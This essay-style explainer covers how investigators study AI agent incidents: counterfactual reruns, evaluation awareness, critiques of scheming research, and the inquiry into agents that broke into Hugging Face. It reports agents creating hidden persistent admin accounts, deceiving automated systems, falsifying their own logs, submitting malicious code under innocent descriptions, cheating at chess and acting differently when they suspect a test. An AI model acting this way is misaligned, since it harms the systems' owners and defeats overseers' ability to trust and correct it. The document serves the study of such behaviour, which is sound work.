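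That result suggests that the answers depended partly on the audience. A more basic difficulty is that a model answering questions after a run works from the text of the run, as a person might use an old diary to explain what he did. It may do this better than a stranger would, because it has the same weights as the agent that acted. But it can easily produce a reason that fits the text and had nothing to do with the action.

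A self-report is more useful if it makes a prediction. An investigator could ask the agent whether it would still have created the account if it had known that the server would never restart, and then run that version. If the agent's answers to many such questions are right, we have a reason to give some weight to its answers about cases nobody can run. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences didn't affect how hard they worked, which is a reason to check self-reports this way before relying on them.

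### Rerunning with one thing changed

An investigator who has the model, its prompt and a copy of the environment can restart a run from a chosen point and change one thing. The table lists five such changes to the security exercise and what we would expect an agent with each objective to do about the lasting account.

| Change | Finishing the task | Pleasing the scorer | Playing a hacker | Valuing access |
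|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the benefit: the agent learns that it won't need to return | Doesn't create it | Creates it only if it expects credit | Still creates it | Still creates it |
| Complete the task early: the agent receives the secret before it has an account | Submits the secret and stops | Submits, unless it thinks the scorer wants to see a break-in | May carry on | Creates it before submitting |
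| Alter the instruction: lasting accounts now lose marks | Creates it only if it can't finish otherwise | Doesn't create it | May create it | Creates it if access matters more than the marks |
| Raise the cost: the account takes 200 more steps | Stops once it costs more than it saves | Stops if the steps threaten its score | Hard to predict | Spends as many steps as access is worth to it |
| Swap the harness: the system prompt describes a careful contractor | Little change | Little change | Large change | Little change |

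The best single test of whether an agent needs a practical reason for access is to remove the benefit of having it. But an agent that kept creating accounts could be playing the role of a hacker, so the experimenter would then have to run it in a different harness, with a prompt that describes a contractor. If the agent stopped creating accounts, a role would be the better explanation. Both harnesses should provide the same tools, because an agent without the tool for creating accounts will create none, whatever its objective.

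When an agent works out the answer early, its next actions show whether it wanted the answer or credit for it. The July agents kept going after they had worked out their answers, which fits the "Pleasing the scorer" column quite well.

Changing the instruction can test different things, depending on the wording. A penalty in marks mainly tests how much the agent cares about its score. A message that the server's owner forbids lasting accounts tests whether the agent respects the owner's wishes. Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.7, which had correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether it believed the attack was authorised. This was hard to see from the original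 record because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

Experimenters can measure how strongly an agent pursues access by increasing the number of steps needed to get it. An agent that wants an account only as a means to something else should use no more steps getting the account than the account will save. If it will use 300 steps to save 60, the saving alone doesn't explain its behavior. The agent could be mistaken about how often it will return, so the experimenter should tell it this clearly.

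A rerun can also show that the agent's original behaviour was unusual. Anthropic's internal research model broke into outside systems, realised that they were real and immediately stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from different points, the model continued its attack in most of the new versions. The original record alone would have been weak evidence that the model stops when it discovers it is doing harm.

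This means that experimenters have to compare rates, and small numbers of runs give rough ones. Suppose agents really create a lasting account in 60% of runs normally and in 30% when they won't need to return. With 20 runs of each kind, the difference we measure will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, since

√( 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 ) = 0.15

An experimenter could easily find a difference of 15 or 45 points. With 100 runs of each kind, the typical error falls to about 7 points. That many runs is practical for a short exercise, but less so for runs that last days, as some of the July agents' did.

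Changing only one thing is also hard. An inserted message may look out of place, and the agent may respond to that as well as to the content. If an experimenter tells an agent that it won't need to return, the agent may infer that somebody is watching, or be reminded of a rule about accounts. One remedy is to make the same change in several ways and check whether the results agree.

### When a model suspects a test

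A model may also behave differently in a rerun or simulation because it thinks it is in one. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But whenever the newer models took a harmful action, they had first written that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

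XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a related disagreement between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models detected that they were being evaluated. After an incident in the institute's own evaluations, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested.

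An agent that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse as a result. It might close a leftover account because it expects a grader to object, or leave the account open because it thinks the server isn't real. So we can't safely assume that models always behave better in tests than in real use, or correct for the difference by adding a few percentage points to every rate of misbehaviour.

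Researchers could study the disagreement by varying how obvious the test is. As the signs of a test disappear, the newer models should keep their advantage over Mythos 5 if better training explains the improvement, but the advantage should shrink if awareness of being tested explains it. It is hard to remove those signs without giving the models access to real systems. Many exercises involve a fictional company with an implausibly convenient weakness, and capable models have been trained on many descriptions of such exercises.

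Summerfield and colleagues doubt that "evaluation awareness" is the right term. In one study they discuss, models could tell better than chance whether a written conversation came from an evaluation. They compare this to a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They are right that recognising a test in someone else's transcript is different from recognising that you are in one. But to predict what an agent will do, we only need to know whether signs of a test change its actions, and they could do that even if the agent has no view of its own situation.

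### Washoe, Nim and scheming models

*Lessons from a Chimp* mainly argues that research on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, has repeated mistakes from earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats, and by the late 1970s many believed that apes could learn language.

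Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. For the rest, he considered the possibility that Nim just kept signing until he got what he wanted. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

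According to Summerfield and colleagues, scheming research has also relied too much on anecdotes, used too few control conditions, lacked a clear theory and described its results in language that assumes intentions. One of their examples is a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that the model can underperform, but we would also expect this result if models tend to follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

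They also suspect that some results are alarming mainly because of the story around them. When a model wavers between instructions to solve maths problems and to let itself be shut down, people see a machine fighting for survival. The same wavering doesn't worry them when the model has been told to recommend one dessert and has information that another is better.

Washoe's swan is a warning for anyone studying lasting access. A single agent that hides an account and writes about coming back makes a memorable story, but we need to know how many other agents had the same opportunity and what they did. We also need to test the story against a more ordinary explanation, which is that agents often leave things behind, including temporary files and half-finished notes. If an agent leaves accounts behind no more often than it leaves useless files, we don't need a special motive to explain the accounts.

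Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that anecdotes are reasonable evidence when the worst case matters most, since a single example proves that something can happen. They reply with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. A single bad call could be a mistake, so we would need to see several before concluding that the player cheats. Another objection is that scheming could be catastrophic, so we should accept weaker evidence for it. They answer that the stakes should affect what we do about a risk, not how likely we think it is. This seems right, though it still allows us to take precautions based on evidence that wouldn't meet a journal's standards.

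A third objection is that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees, so researchers who run every control condition before publishing may end up describing models nobody uses any more. The paper concedes this, and asks only for a better balance between speed and rigour.

The hardest objection to contrasting scheming with following instructions is that an agent can do both. Summerfield and colleagues reply that if scheming is only a way of following instructions, it is much less worrying and needs a different name. This reply is harder to accept now than it was in 2025, because the July agents deceived automated systems and broke into another company while trying to pass a test that people had set them, and nobody had written a story to tempt them into it. The intrusion doesn't prove every earlier claim about scheming, but it strengthens the case for counting and control groups, since more than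 a thousand long records contain enough striking sentences to illustrate almost any theory.

### Were the July agents acting out stories?

Rao thinks this has already happened. His essay, from a newsletter section he describes as AI-assisted, takes its main ideas from two short stories. In James Thurber's "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty", small events set off Mitty's elaborate daydreams. When he passes a hospital, he imagines he is a great surgeon. In what Rao calls the Mitty effect, a real but slight cue brings a whole story to mind, and people treat the story's details as if they had observed them.

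The other story is Isaac Asimov's "Reason", in which a robot called QT-1 runs a power station. It decides that the station's energy converter is a god, and runs the station perfectly because serving the god involves the same work. The QT effect occurs when a false story leads to successful action, so nothing corrects the story.

In Rao's reading, the July agents resembled a competent Walter Mitty. They turned a research paper's account of scoring into an imagined world in which anyone who had seen an answer was "poisoned", a clean record was precious and some agents had to make sacrifices for the rest. Words such as "collective" and "authorization" helped them organise their work, even if nothing in their situation matched those words. Rao observes that the "GO" that persuaded one hesitant agent to attack changed only what the situation meant, without giving the agent any new ability.

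This helps explain why the records read so much like an adventure, and it fits the persona account of how models learn to behave. But the agents may have made their central mistake without being caught up in a story, since the paper and their instructions both gave them some reason to expect a strict scorer. They could simply have held an ordinary false belief, like a careful student who prepares for a question that never comes up. To test which explanation is right, we could tell agents in an early message that the scorer checks only the answer. Agents with an ordinary false belief should then submit their answers and stop, while agents caught up in a story might well go on organising experiments and calling for volunteers.

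Rao proposes other variations. Experimenters could let agents share facts but remove the social vocabulary, describe the other agents as competitors, or let agents read old notes but not send messages. The first would be particularly useful for understanding why agents seek access, because some July agents gathered credentials for "the collective". If agents stopped doing so when the notes contained the same technical information without mentioning peers or a swarm, part of their objective would have come from the social language.

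Rao finds the Mitty effect in human interpreters as well. Dwarkesh Patel's essay turned the records into a history of civilisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw predictions from the AI safety community coming true, including in the agents' cooperation, though habits from training could also explain that cooperation. Security experts who saw only a badly secured test were also fitting the records to a story, because agents can do something new with an ordinary fault. Rao asks each side to say what observation would count against its interpretation. He concludes that the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown them inventing an independent final goal.

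### How METR would investigate an incident

In late July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the intrusion, METR proposed a standard way to investigate such cases, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

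Investigators would first establish what the agents did, including which models took part, how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause or only this instance of the behaviour.

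Investigators can't answer these questions from a record alone. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, it recommends removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

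The inquiry that followed at OpenAI was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, collaboration, concealment, and, in a question OpenAI added, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done anything worse, and how training had produced it.

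### What went wrong with the evidence

The choice of records mattered a great deal. OpenAI first supplied about 80, and later some 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Records chosen this way will make agents look preoccupied with intrusion. Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and found that most of the relevant agents were missing from the records. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided about 1,200 records of agents that had used the message board, some of which the investigators already had.

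Their understanding changed with each visit. They had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, to be a stage of a project, and discovered on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Until then, they could not follow individual agents through the messages or work out who had given orders to whom. On that visit they also learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

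OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators received records, even in the final set, only of those that used the board or showed signs of the intrusion. They couldn't compare these with agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board. Such a comparison would help show how much of what the agents pursued came from their tasks and how much from one another.

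The period was also a poor one for studying lasting access. Agents created administrator accounts on OpenAI's own systems on 26 June and 19 July. The inquiry formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one record from before 7 July, and 19 July was outside their remit.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators used around $400,000 worth of computing on AI analysts, which wrote more than a thousand pages. The analysts overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one graph and invented differences between two sets of records. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. One analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

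That error is a particular problem for questions about motive, because an analyst that accepts an agent's reasons will report the objective the agent claimed to have. To guard against this, investigators could give some analysts only the agent's actions, without its reasoning, and see whether they infer the same objective. They could also mix in records from models with planted objectives to measure how often the analysts identify those objectives correctly.

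Wijk and colleagues also report that OpenAI limited them to thirty direct excerpts from chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase the rest, and that they sometimes weren't sure what a passage meant. They say the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The most serious obstacle was that the investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access to it either. There are good security reasons for locking away a model that has just broken into another company, but as a result the investigators could neither question the model nor restart a run with one thing changed. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other 5%, but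 rerunning Sol would show only what Sol tends to do, and the two models may have had different reasons for the same actions.
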